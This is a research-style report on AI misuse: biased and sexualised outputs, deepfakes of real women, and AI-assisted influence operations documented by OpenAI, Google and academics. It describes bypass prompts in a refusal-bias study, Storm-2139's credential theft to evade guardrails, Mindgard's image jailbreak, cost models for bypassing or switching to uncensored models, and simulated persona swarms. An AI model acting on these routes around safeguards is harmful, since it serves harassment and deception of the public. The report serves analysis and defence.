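Some AI-generated videos spread both misinformation and racist stereotypes. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) describes one that shows several Black women screaming and pounding on a door, with a caption saying that a store is under attack. A viewer who takes it for real footage believes in an attack that never happened and sees a stereotype apparently confirmed. Axios reports that tools such as Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora can easily make such videos from a short description, even one with typing errors.

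### Sexist text and unequal refusals

HateBench includes gender among its identity categories, so its results include text that attacks women, men or non-binary people as a group. In the replication, between about 38% and 53% of the answers were hateful, depending on the identity category. The share was highest for religion and lowest for disability and sexuality, with gender somewhere in between.

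Gendered harassment is usually directed at or written about a particular person, and uses that person's sex or gender to attack them. The message may contain no statement about women in general. A filter designed to detect attacks on groups could therefore miss a cruel judgement of one woman's body, although the company's separate rules on harassment would still forbid it.

Chatbots that seem ordinary can also use the language of sexist communities. The writer Molly White tested a custom chatbot called Looksmaxxing GPT, which OpenAI's page of custom GPTs ranked sixth in its "Lifestyle" category. "Looksmaxxing" means trying to become as attractive as possible, and much of its vocabulary comes from incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. The chatbot analysed a photograph of a man and rated him "subhuman". Although the target was a man, the rating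 reflects a worldview that ranks both sexes by their sexual value. Users can receive this kind of abuse just by uploading a photograph for assessment, without bypassing any safeguards.

A chatbot can also treat men and women unequally in what it refuses. Balestri (2025), in *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models*, sent sexual, violent and drug-related requests to an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and compared the results with an earlier test of ChatGPT-4o. Balestri put every request inside the same bypass prompt and repeated each one 30 times. Twelve of the 16 requests allowed a comparison by gender, with four about men, four about women and four that mentioned no gender.

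| Requests accepted | ChatGPT-4o (June 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| No gender mentioned | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| About men | 55.8% | 68.3% |
| About women | 6.7% | 33.3% |

ChatGPT accepted requests about men more often than requests about women, by 49 percentage points. The gap was 35 points for Gemini, mainly because it accepted more requests about women. ChatGPT accepted one violent request 80% of the time when it was about a man and never when it was about a woman, while Gemini accepted it 93% and 47% of the time.

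Balestri doubts, with reason, that this counts as progress. A model could also treat the sexes equally by refusing to help with violence against either, which would be safer. Gemini's answers also contained a stereotype. Those about attacking a woman often assumed that the attacker could overpower her, while those about attacking a man more often assumed a weapon.

Accepting a sexual request can be harmless. One answer that counted as accepted dealt mostly with consent, trust and communication, which is reasonable advice. If a chatbot gives such advice about men's bodies but refuses the same question about women's as indecent, the refusal is unequal treatment. In one pair of sexual requests, ChatGPT accepted the one about men 87% of the time and the one about women 7% of the time. Gemini accepted them 60% and 57% of the time, a difference of one answer in 30.

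Each group contained only four requests, so a single request can move an average by up to 25 percentage points. The overall rates are therefore a poor guide to how either product treats men and women in general. The study also measured whether the models accepted a request, and accepting one does not always produce a sexist text. But a gap between 80% and zero on matching violent requests is too large to be due to sampling chance, and it shows that changing the sex of the person in a request can determine whether a bypass works.

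### Sexualised images of real women

A sexualised image of a real person can do harm without a caption or argument. It can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake. Guardrails have to account for whether she consented, which the image does not show.

The best-documented case of people deliberately defeating those guardrails involves a group that Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls Storm-2139. According to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025), Microsoft says that members used compromised customer credentials to get into accounts with access to AI services, and then bypassed the safeguards. They sold that access along with instructions for making prohibited material, including nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities.

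The service was Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* identifies the image generator as DALL-E. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* accuses the group of generating "images depicting misogyny" and intimate images of celebrities. In a feature on the case, Microsoft says six people built the tools, in a scheme it calls "hacking-as-a-service". Four of them, in Iran, England, Hong Kong and Vietnam, are defendants. The complaint alleges that ten others used the tools to make images.

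These are Microsoft's allegations, from a lawsuit it filed in December 2024. Microsoft kept the images and prompts out of its filings and did not name the celebrities, to avoid spreading the material further. This protects the victims but prevents outsiders from judging how explicit the images were. Stolen credentials also make account suspension a weaker guardrail, because suspending the account behind a prohibited image may lock out the customer whose credentials were stolen while the person who made the image moves on to another account.

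A year later, some users were getting sexualised images of ordinary women without a jailbreak. The Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025) summarised an investigation by the magazine WIRED into bikini deepfakes made with Gemini and ChatGPT. One Reddit user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace the sari with a bikini, and another user replied with the altered image. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED reported them, and it had banned the forum where they appeared. In WIRED's own limited tests, basic requests in plain English were enough to turn photographs of fully clothed women into bikini pictures.

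A picture of someone in a bikini shows slightly too little skin to trigger a nudity filter. A shopper may want to see herself in a bikini before buying it, and a fashion company may want to put one on a model who has signed a contract. A tool that allows these edits has to rely on the user's word that the person pictured has consented.

Figures for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, give an idea of how often people will make such images if they can. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of Grok's images from an episode in January 2026. It estimated that users were generating about 190 sexualised images a minute, around 65% of all the images Grok produced, according to the magazine shado. There is no comparable count for ChatGPT or Gemini.

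ChatGPT has also produced sexualised images that its users had not described. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* carries a BBC report from June 2026 on work by Mindgard, a British AI security company. Mindgard's researchers slightly altered a widely shared prompt for humorous pictures. The altered version named no subject, and ChatGPT responded with images that Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called "very gruesome, sometimes sexualised". InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) adds that some of the images showed severe injuries or hinted at sexual crimes.

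OpenAI told the BBC that it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. According to MyJoyOnline, which also carries the report, the researchers then made further small changes and still got disturbing images. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the approach also worked on Grok in July, and that the results included nude women. The BBC did not publish the prompt, and nobody has reported how often it succeeded, so the finding shows that the weakness existed but not how common it was. A filter that screens requests for sexual or violent words would find none in a prompt like this, so only a check on the finished image could stop it.

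Rules about nudity also don't cover the removal of religious head coverings, which some women would find just as degrading as being undressed. In October 2026 the Guardian tested whether chatbots would remove these coverings from women in simulated portraits. ChatGPT and Grok removed a hijab on request, and Gemini did so when asked to make the woman look more "western" (Young, 2026, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*). *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that some chatbots that removed head coverings refused requests to remove a dress.

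If a woman wears a headscarf out of religious conviction, a stranger who circulates a picture edited to remove it exposes her in a way she chose to avoid, and singles her out for both her sex and her faith. By the usual measure of how much skin a picture shows, the edit is only a minor change of style. It is harmless if she asks for it.

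## How single outputs become campaigns

A campaign needs text, accounts or websites to publish it, and an audience. Language models have made the text almost free, but they help much less with getting credible accounts, followers and coverage in real news outlets. The difficulty of getting these now limits most campaigns more than writing does.

### Which parts of the work a model can do

Before chatbots, people wrote most of the posts in an influence operation. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates the cost of this work from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. Writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour, at an average cost of about $0.44 a post. A model can draft the same post in seconds for a small fraction of a cent, and it can also rewrite other people's work. According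 to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, the Russian network CopyCop used AI to plagiarise, translate and edit mainstream news, and published over 19,000 articles a month.

Translation used to require staff who knew the target language well, and their mistakes often exposed their campaigns. Musser lists stilted phrasing and literally translated idioms among the clues. In 2025 CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, added sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025).

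A model can also phrase one message in a thousand ways. This defeats searches for identical posts, a method investigators have long relied on, but the campaigns leave other traces. The Insider reported that about 80% of the accounts in one pro-Trump network on X were created in September and October 2024, and that a quarter of the posts appeared faster than anyone could type.

A model can quickly invent a person with a name, a home town and opinions, but it can't give that person years of earlier posts or real friends. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) studied 686 AI-run accounts on X that mostly supported Republican candidates in the 2024 US elections. The accounts had an average of 24 followers, most of which seemed to be fake.

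The network partly made up for this by replying to other people's posts. Older bots could do little more than repeat a slogan, but a language model can respond to the post's subject, and the post's readers can see its reply. A typical reply from the network got several dozen views. Generated comments can also mislead programs that use the discussion around a story to judge whether it is true. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which comments under a false story had this effect.

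News coverage is harder to obtain, because a chatbot can draw a convincing front page but cannot make an editor run the story. The CopyCop network set up 35 sites that looked like local US news outlets. When Recorded Future examined them, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news and may have been held for later use. CopyCop relied heavily on pro-Russian influencers with existing followers to spread its stories.

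### What a million posts would cost

The cost of a campaign is roughly the sum of three amounts:

cost = text + accounts + staff

A campaign of one million posts, each 60 tokens long (about 45 words), would need 60 million output tokens. In autumn 2026 OpenAI charged $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-6 family, so the text would cost $30.

Providers also charge for input, which includes the instructions and any post the model is answering. Assuming 500 input tokens per generated post, the input costs more than the output.

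| OpenAI model | Output only | Output and input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $30 | $80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $600 | $1,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $3,000 | $8,000 |

The output would cost $90 at the price Google listed in May 2026 for its low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Models that reason before they answer can cost more, because Google bills their "thinking" tokens as output.

An account that posts 20 times a day for 30 days publishes 600 posts, so a million posts require about 1,667 accounts. If the platform closes each account after ten days, the campaign needs 5,000 accounts. Accounts may also post less than 20 times a day. Those that Linvill and Warren studied published about 190 posts each in roughly eight months. At that rate, a million posts over the same period would take about 5,300 accounts.

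An empty account is cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what suppliers charge for the text-message verification that a new account needs. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. At the US price, 1,667 verifications would cost about $430, but some attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one supplier and over 90% of the time with another. At a 21% success rate, 1,667 successful verifications would cost about $2,100 if the supplier charged for failures.

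That money buys accounts with no history and no followers. Building an account that people trust takes time, and that work is lost if the platform suspends the account. Musser notes that maintaining a large set of accounts often costs more than producing the content.

Staff are the largest expense if someone reads every post before it goes out. At Musser's average of $0.44 per post, a million handwritten posts would cost $440,000. If three in four of a model's drafts are usable and a person checks each one, Musser estimates savings of about $3 million on 10 million posts. A million posts would still cost about $140,000, mostly in wages. The wage figures come from Russia and the checking speeds from studies of programmers, so the true cost could be very different. Even at a tenth of that estimate, GPT-6 Luna's $80 would be a tiny part of the budget.

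An operator who doesn't check the model's output could run the whole campaign for a few hundred dollars, plus the wages of whoever runs the software. Any mistakes the model makes would then be posted. The Conversation's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* describes "fox8", a network of over a thousand bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams in 2023. Researchers found it because the bots had posted ChatGPT's refusals.

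### GPT-4chan, a campaign that needed no accounts

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released bots on 4chan's Politically Incorrect board, an anonymous forum notorious for racism. According to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*, he had trained their language model, nicknamed GPT-4chan, on three years of the board's posts. Kilcher did not need to bypass any safeguards because the model had learned to write like the board's users.

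Users became suspicious of one bot and argued about it for two days. Some thought it was a team of undercover government officials. According to The Next Web, the biggest clue was its many empty replies. People on the board also post replies without text, but they usually attach an image, which the bot could not do.

Most users did not realise that nine other bots had been running for the previous 24 hours. The bots wrote about 15,000 posts that day, more than a tenth of all posts on the board by Kilcher's account. Kilcher then adjusted and ran them for another day, bringing the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

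*Automated Trolling*, an academic paper on the episode, links the slow detection to the board's anonymity. Where accounts have profiles, users can check how old an account is and what else it has posted. A bot operator on 4chan needed almost no effort to get past such checks. Fortune (2022) reported that AI ethicists called the stunt irresponsible experimentation on people and said it made an already toxic community worse. The bots wrote a tenth of the posts, but nobody knows how many readers they influenced.

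### Coordinated personas in simulations

More recent research deals with groups of AI personas that work together over long periods. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group whose members keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varying tones, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Much of the article forecasts what swarms could do, and most of the experimental evidence comes from simulations in which AI also plays the audience.

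In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI agents. They instructed ten to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, while the other 40 played ordinary users. In one version the ten knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they regularly discussed and agreed on a strategy.

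| Result | Goal only | Knew teammates | Agreed on strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what campaign agents reshared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reshares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Agents that knew their teammates promoted one another nearly as much as agents that planned together. On the other three measures, knowing teammates brought only about 40% to 60% of the improvement that came with joint planning. Orlando and colleagues' conclusion that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as planning together therefore holds for only one of the four measures. The researchers ran each version three times, so small differences may be due to chance.

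The campaign agents' posts were also much more similar to one another in meaning than ordinary users' posts, scoring about 0.9 on a similarity measure compared with about 0.6. Investigators might therefore still detect a campaign that rewords every message if they compare meaning instead of wording.

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 to simulate a much larger campaign, from planning and writing to replying and adjusting. In the main experiments, 1,000 campaign accounts tried to influence 10,000 simulated civilians, and another run had ten times as many of each. The researchers repeated each main experiment without the campaign and compared how far opinions moved on a 0-to-10 scale. The campaign raised both trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34.

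Those shifts depend heavily on rules that the researchers wrote. When a civilian sees a post, a model rates how persuasive it is. A formula then calculates the change in opinion by multiplying that rating by the civilian's trust in the source, a weight for repetition and several other factors. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The campaign had one account for every ten civilians, a far higher ratio than a few hundred accounts would have on the whole of X.

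The experiment shows that an open-weight model can run thousands of coordinated personas without help from a commercial chatbot. But the campaign had its accounts from the start in both simulations, so neither tested how hard it is to obtain and keep credible ones.

### Coordinated personas on real platforms

The networks that researchers have found on X are much cruder than a swarm. By mid-September 2024, the 686 accounts in Linvill and Warren's study had published about 130,000 posts and received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost for every 53 posts. The accounts never answered replies, so they did not meet Schroeder and colleagues' requirement that a swarm adapt to responses. People had also chosen at least some of the profile images.

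The network seems to have grown later. Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, refers to more than 1,300 AI-assisted accounts in what appears to be the same network. The Insider put the network's total reach at 4.7 million views. One person who scrolls past a hundred replies adds a hundred views to that total.

Researchers may be finding mainly the careless networks. Both fox8 and the network that Linvill and Warren studied were exposed by posts containing text that showed a language model had written them. A network whose operators checked its posts would be harder to find, so the absence of a documented swarm is only weak evidence that none exists.

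### When a bypass is worth an operator's effort

Operators can produce much campaign material without bypassing a chatbot's safeguards. Linvill and Warren found mostly opinions and few outright falsehoods in the material they studied, and a chatbot has little reason to refuse to write opinions. An operator who wants open hate or false medical claims may have to bypass the safeguards, use an open-weight model, or pay someone to write the text.

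| | Commercial model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Usually higher | Often good enough for short posts and filler articles |
| Cost | Low price per post and almost no set-up | Equipment and skilled staff, then a low cost per post |
| Refusals | Depend on the model and request, and a bypass can stop working | Some models refuse, but altered versions rarely do |
| Risk of detection | The provider can see requests and close accounts, and platforms can spot the posts | No provider sees the requests, but platforms can still spot the posts |

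Refusals add little to the cost of generating text. Even if only 2% of requests succeeded, a million posts would take 50 million requests, which would cost about $4,000 on GPT-6 Luna if refusals are about as long as posts. The operator's bigger problem is that 49 million refused requests would be very conspicuous to a provider that monitors accounts.

Musser's model shows how refusals and suspensions affect the choice. Let p₁ be the share of the commercial model's drafts that are usable, and p₂ the share for the open-weight model. Let c be the cost of generating and checking one draft, λ the chance that a draft leads to a suspension, and P the cost of starting again with a new account. The commercial model is cheaper if

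λP < c × (p₁ − p₂) ÷ p₂

The left side is the expected cost of suspensions per draft. The right side is what the commercial model saves per draft because staff waste less time on unusable ones. If each draft costs $0.10 to generate and check, and 90% of the commercial model's drafts are usable compared with 80% of the open-weight model's, the right side is $0.0125. Starting again after a suspension costs $6.84 in Musser's average case, so the commercial model is not worth using if suspensions come more often than about once every 550 drafts. If refusals reduce its usable share to 80%, it has no advantage even without suspensions.

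An operator who checks nothing has a very small c, so better drafts save almost no money, and even rare suspensions make the open-weight model cheaper.

Providers' monitoring can drive an operator away from a commercial model without stopping the campaign. Musser estimates that if the operator's only alternative were to write by hand, a provider would need about a 4% chance of detecting misuse in each output to make the operator give up the model. If the operator can use an open-weight model that is 90% as reliable as the commercial one, a chance of about 0.2% is enough, but the operator then switches to the open-weight model. Over 10 million posts, the monitoring in this case adds less than $250,000 to the operator's costs.

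Switching also has a set-up cost. In one of Musser's examples, an operator spends $600 adapting an open-weight model to match the commercial one, and recovers the money after between 38,000 and 420,000 posts. These estimates date from 2023, so the exact thresholds are probably out of date, but they still suggest that a bypass makes most sense for small jobs where quality matters, such as one forged picture or a handful of articles. It may also suit people who cannot run a model themselves. Musser adds that propagandists may prefer a familiar tool even when another is cheaper.

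Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that operations using AI put quantity ahead of quality. CopyCop probably writes its articles with two uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on its own equipment. Recorded Future describes this as an alternative to relying on Western AI companies.

The network that Linvill and Warren studied first used an OpenAI model, then switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, an open-weight model altered to refuse less. The switch freed the network from OpenAI's refusals and account controls but did not keep it hidden, because Dolphin's output often included the model's name as a signature and nobody removed it before posting.

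## What known operations did with ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI and Google look for influence operations among their users, close the accounts they find and publish some of the cases. The operators mostly asked for things a chatbot will write for anyone, such as translations, short comments and work reports. Their material usually reached a large audience only when an account with many followers or a real news outlet published it.

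### How OpenAI rates an operation's reach

OpenAI rates most of the operations it exposes on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far a message has spread beyond the accounts that first posted it. The scale comes from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank.

| Category | How far the message has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
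| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media |
| 5 | Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response, violence or other concrete action |

In 2024, none of the first five operations that OpenAI exposed scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. OpenAI's ratings in 2026 range from 1 to 5.

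A higher category doesn't always mean more readers. One article on a regional news site can put an operation in Category 4 even if hardly anyone reads it, while a campaign with hundreds of thousands of social media views can stay in Category 3. The scale also measures only spread, not whether anyone believed the message.

### One prompt, seven tweets

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers four influence operations. One, which OpenAI calls "Fish Food", supplied text to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users, at least some of them probably in Russia, usually wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English or Spanish. Some of the posts appeared on Rybar's accounts, and others on X and Telegram accounts that declared no link to Rybar and seemed to belong to people in different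 parts of the world. OpenAI matched the posts to ChatGPT's output but could not establish how the text reached those accounts.

In one case a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

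This comparison is fairly good because the same model wrote all the tweets at the same time for the same purpose. But the wording differed from tweet to tweet, and OpenAI gives follower counts for only the two extremes. Follower counts also may not explain the whole gap. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The larger account got roughly one view for every four followers, and the smaller one got one for every 15. Reposts, X's recommendations or a better-written tweet could explain the rest.

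On Telegram, the operation used a batch of comments written by ChatGPT to imitate a conversation. Four channels posted comments from the batch, with two channels quoting the other two, so a reader would have seen one channel apparently agreeing with another.

The same user also asked ChatGPT for help with business plans. One prompt asked it to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including a network of amplifiers and paid articles in French-language media. Another asked it to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, which would recruit local agents and organise large events. The most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year, far more than the campaign's text would cost. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the plans, and no mainstream outlet that had picked up the operation's posts. It rated Fish Food at the top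 of Category 3.

### Articles in real news outlets

Two other operations in the February report did worse than Fish Food on social media but received a higher rating. "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader from Russia whom the Argentine authorities had arrested. Its users were in several countries, very likely including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and the activity in Pakistan was connected to a for-hire operator. The users translated articles about the case from Russian into Argentine Spanish and ran Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets.

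Other ChatGPT accounts in the network then wrote comments on those articles, so the operation's comments were mostly replies to its own content. The main exception was a series of complaints about the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". The operation posted them under the magazine's posts about music, and one got the reply "eh????". A user pasted instructions into ChatGPT that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Even so, the Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and got fewer than ten reactions per post.

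The operation OpenAI called "No Bell" used a single ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, to produce articles and posts about African politics. They generally praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. The name comes from an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none.

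Many of No Bell's longer articles appeared on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. A photograph used with his name also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. His byline was on 53 articles online, and South Africa's *Sunday Independent* had published at least one. Each published article probably made the next one easier to place, because an editor who searched for his name would find his earlier articles.

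Both operations tried to hide that AI had written their text. They removed em dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots, and this left a garbled sentence on one Ghanaian site. The user behind No Bell also asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist. These measures were meant to deceive editors and readers, not to bypass ChatGPT's guardrails.

OpenAI put Trolling Stone and No Bell at the low end of Category 4 because news sites had published some of their articles. It could not confirm how Trolling Stone's articles were submitted or why the outlets accepted them. Fluent writing no doubt helped, but a newsroom could have stopped Godsin by checking the unknown author's credentials, which requires no knowledge of AI.

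An Iranian operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) calls "Bogus Bylines", used the same method on a larger scale. It placed almost 100 articles under invented names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI compared the campaigns that the Iranian operators and a Russian group had described in ChatGPT. Campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

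### Invented institutions

Fake experts are more convincing when an institution backs them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts with an address in Israel. Its website claimed that its experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The site also ranked countries in a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia.

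ChatGPT wrote none of this. Operators in Russia used it mainly for posts promoting the institute's articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and for replies to real Substack users that usually invited them to follow the institute. They told ChatGPT to remove any sign in the language that they were Russian. The website's text did not go through this step, and one article called Germany's former three-party government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. A German would have written *Ampelkoalition*.

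One operator also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel that attacked Ukraine and the German government, and another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at readers in five countries. These channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, many more than the institute's own accounts had. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of this case. Researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). UNICEF denied being a partner, although the website still listed it as one (Council on Foreign Relations, *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*). The website kept publishing after OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI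 could not determine whether they were connected to the operators in Russia.

The operation with the highest rating was "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America. In October OpenAI put it in Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The operators also used an institution, a "Social Research Center" that they ran through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. It hired local people who apparently did real research without knowing that they worked for Russians.

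Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, though they did use it to make fake leaked documents. The Category 5 rating therefore measures the reach of the whole operation and is weak evidence of how far ChatGPT's text spread. Much of what the centre published seems to have been its employees' own research.

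### A campaign that went ahead after a refusal

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. She had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which had six parts, including negative comments about her, fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies.

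At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a report on the campaign's progress. The report covered five of the plan's six subjects and listed hashtags that the operators claimed to have launched. OpenAI searched for one of them and found it on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, with memes that matched the plan. None of the posts seemed to come from OpenAI's models. A Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators probably used another tool.

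Almost nobody saw the posts that OpenAI found. By late November, no video on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views. Posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no reactions, and the most viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 campaign accounts within days. But those accounts can't have had long to build an audience.

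The refusal didn't stop the operators. It may have delayed the campaign or made the plan worse, but there is no version written with ChatGPT's help to compare it with. An organisation as large as the one in the user's reports can easily do without ChatGPT. The reports described at least 300 people doing this work in one province, thousands of accounts, and experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

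The campaign against Takaichi was a small part of what the user called "cyber special operations", which mainly targeted critics of the Chinese Communist Party. One report counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. Operators who inflate their results for their superiors would be unlikely to invent such a low figure.

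Engagement is a poor measure of harassment, though, because a threat can work even if only its target reads it. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, Jie Lijian. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such images spreading online in August 2023. Another campaign tied three dissidents to a sex scandal, and OpenAI found matching posts that often used homophobic and pornographic language. The user claimed that some targets had posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI could not verify this and did not give the operation as a whole a Breakout rating.

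### Electricity bills, tariffs and antisemitism

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably operated from China. The first, "Data Center Bandwagon", seems to have belonged to a private company working for provincial governments. It used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips about data centres raising Americans' electricity bills. Accounts posing as ordinary Americans posted this material on X, often with links to real news stories.

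That group also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident better known as Teacher Li, but it refused to write personal attacks on him. Another request was for messages, supposedly from Chinese immigrants, encouraging a YouTuber who had been a police officer in China and now lived in the United States to talk about the failures of American policy. ChatGPT had less reason to refuse this request because the messages were friendly and the deception was in who sent them.

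The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", generated cartoons and short comments criticising US trade policy. Its users asked for cartoons that showed Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also generated large batches of Chinese-language comments on other subjects. Some of these comments spread antisemitic claims, such as "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion", and are the clearest example of hate speech in OpenAI's 2026 cases. OpenAI does not publish the prompts or say how many of the comments were antisemitic.

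Both campaigns were in Category 1, and most of the posts OpenAI identified drew little or no response. Accounts linked to the second group also spread a false story that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had written those posts.

### What is known about Gemini

Google publishes much less about influence operations than OpenAI does. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) deals mostly with hacking and covers propaganda in a few paragraphs. In February it reported that operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia had used Gemini to do research, translate, and write articles and code. They were producing political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters. Google closed the accounts and said it had not found the generated content in circulation.

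The content may never have been used, or Google may not have found it. A printed poster, for example, may never appear online. The operator in OpenAI's No Bell case probably did use Gemini's output. The operator asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Gemini, and on another occasion asked ChatGPT to alter a picture that seemed to come from Gemini. The altered picture became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya.

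In May Google Threat Intelligence Group repeated that it had not found the content in circulation and that AI had given these campaigns no breakthrough. It also reported that operators had become better at building software for their own work and that more of them were using AI-generated narration on contentious political subjects. The report describes a video from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, that plays part of a journalist's genuine report and then continues in what was probably an AI clone of the journalist's voice. Google found the video by monitoring the open internet and did not link it to Gemini, so it is evidence of how campaigns use AI, not of what Gemini allowed.

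Google's September findings were similar. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Iranian operators used generative AI to write narratives and to prepare image-generator prompts for pictures to go with false identities. A Russian group experimented with AI in bots that searched Telegram channels for information of interest to the authorities, which is closer to surveillance than persuasion. Google had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots, such as the persona swarms that researchers have simulated, in a live influence campaign.

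Google has given few numbers. In January 2025 it attributed 75% of the influence-operation use it had detected on Gemini to Iran, as VOA reported. Because the figure covers only detected use, Iranian operators may have used Gemini most or may have been the easiest to recognise.

### Which requests involved a bypass

None of OpenAI's cases from February, June or August includes an elaborate jailbreak. The table separates requests that looked ordinary from those a guardrail might have been expected to stop.

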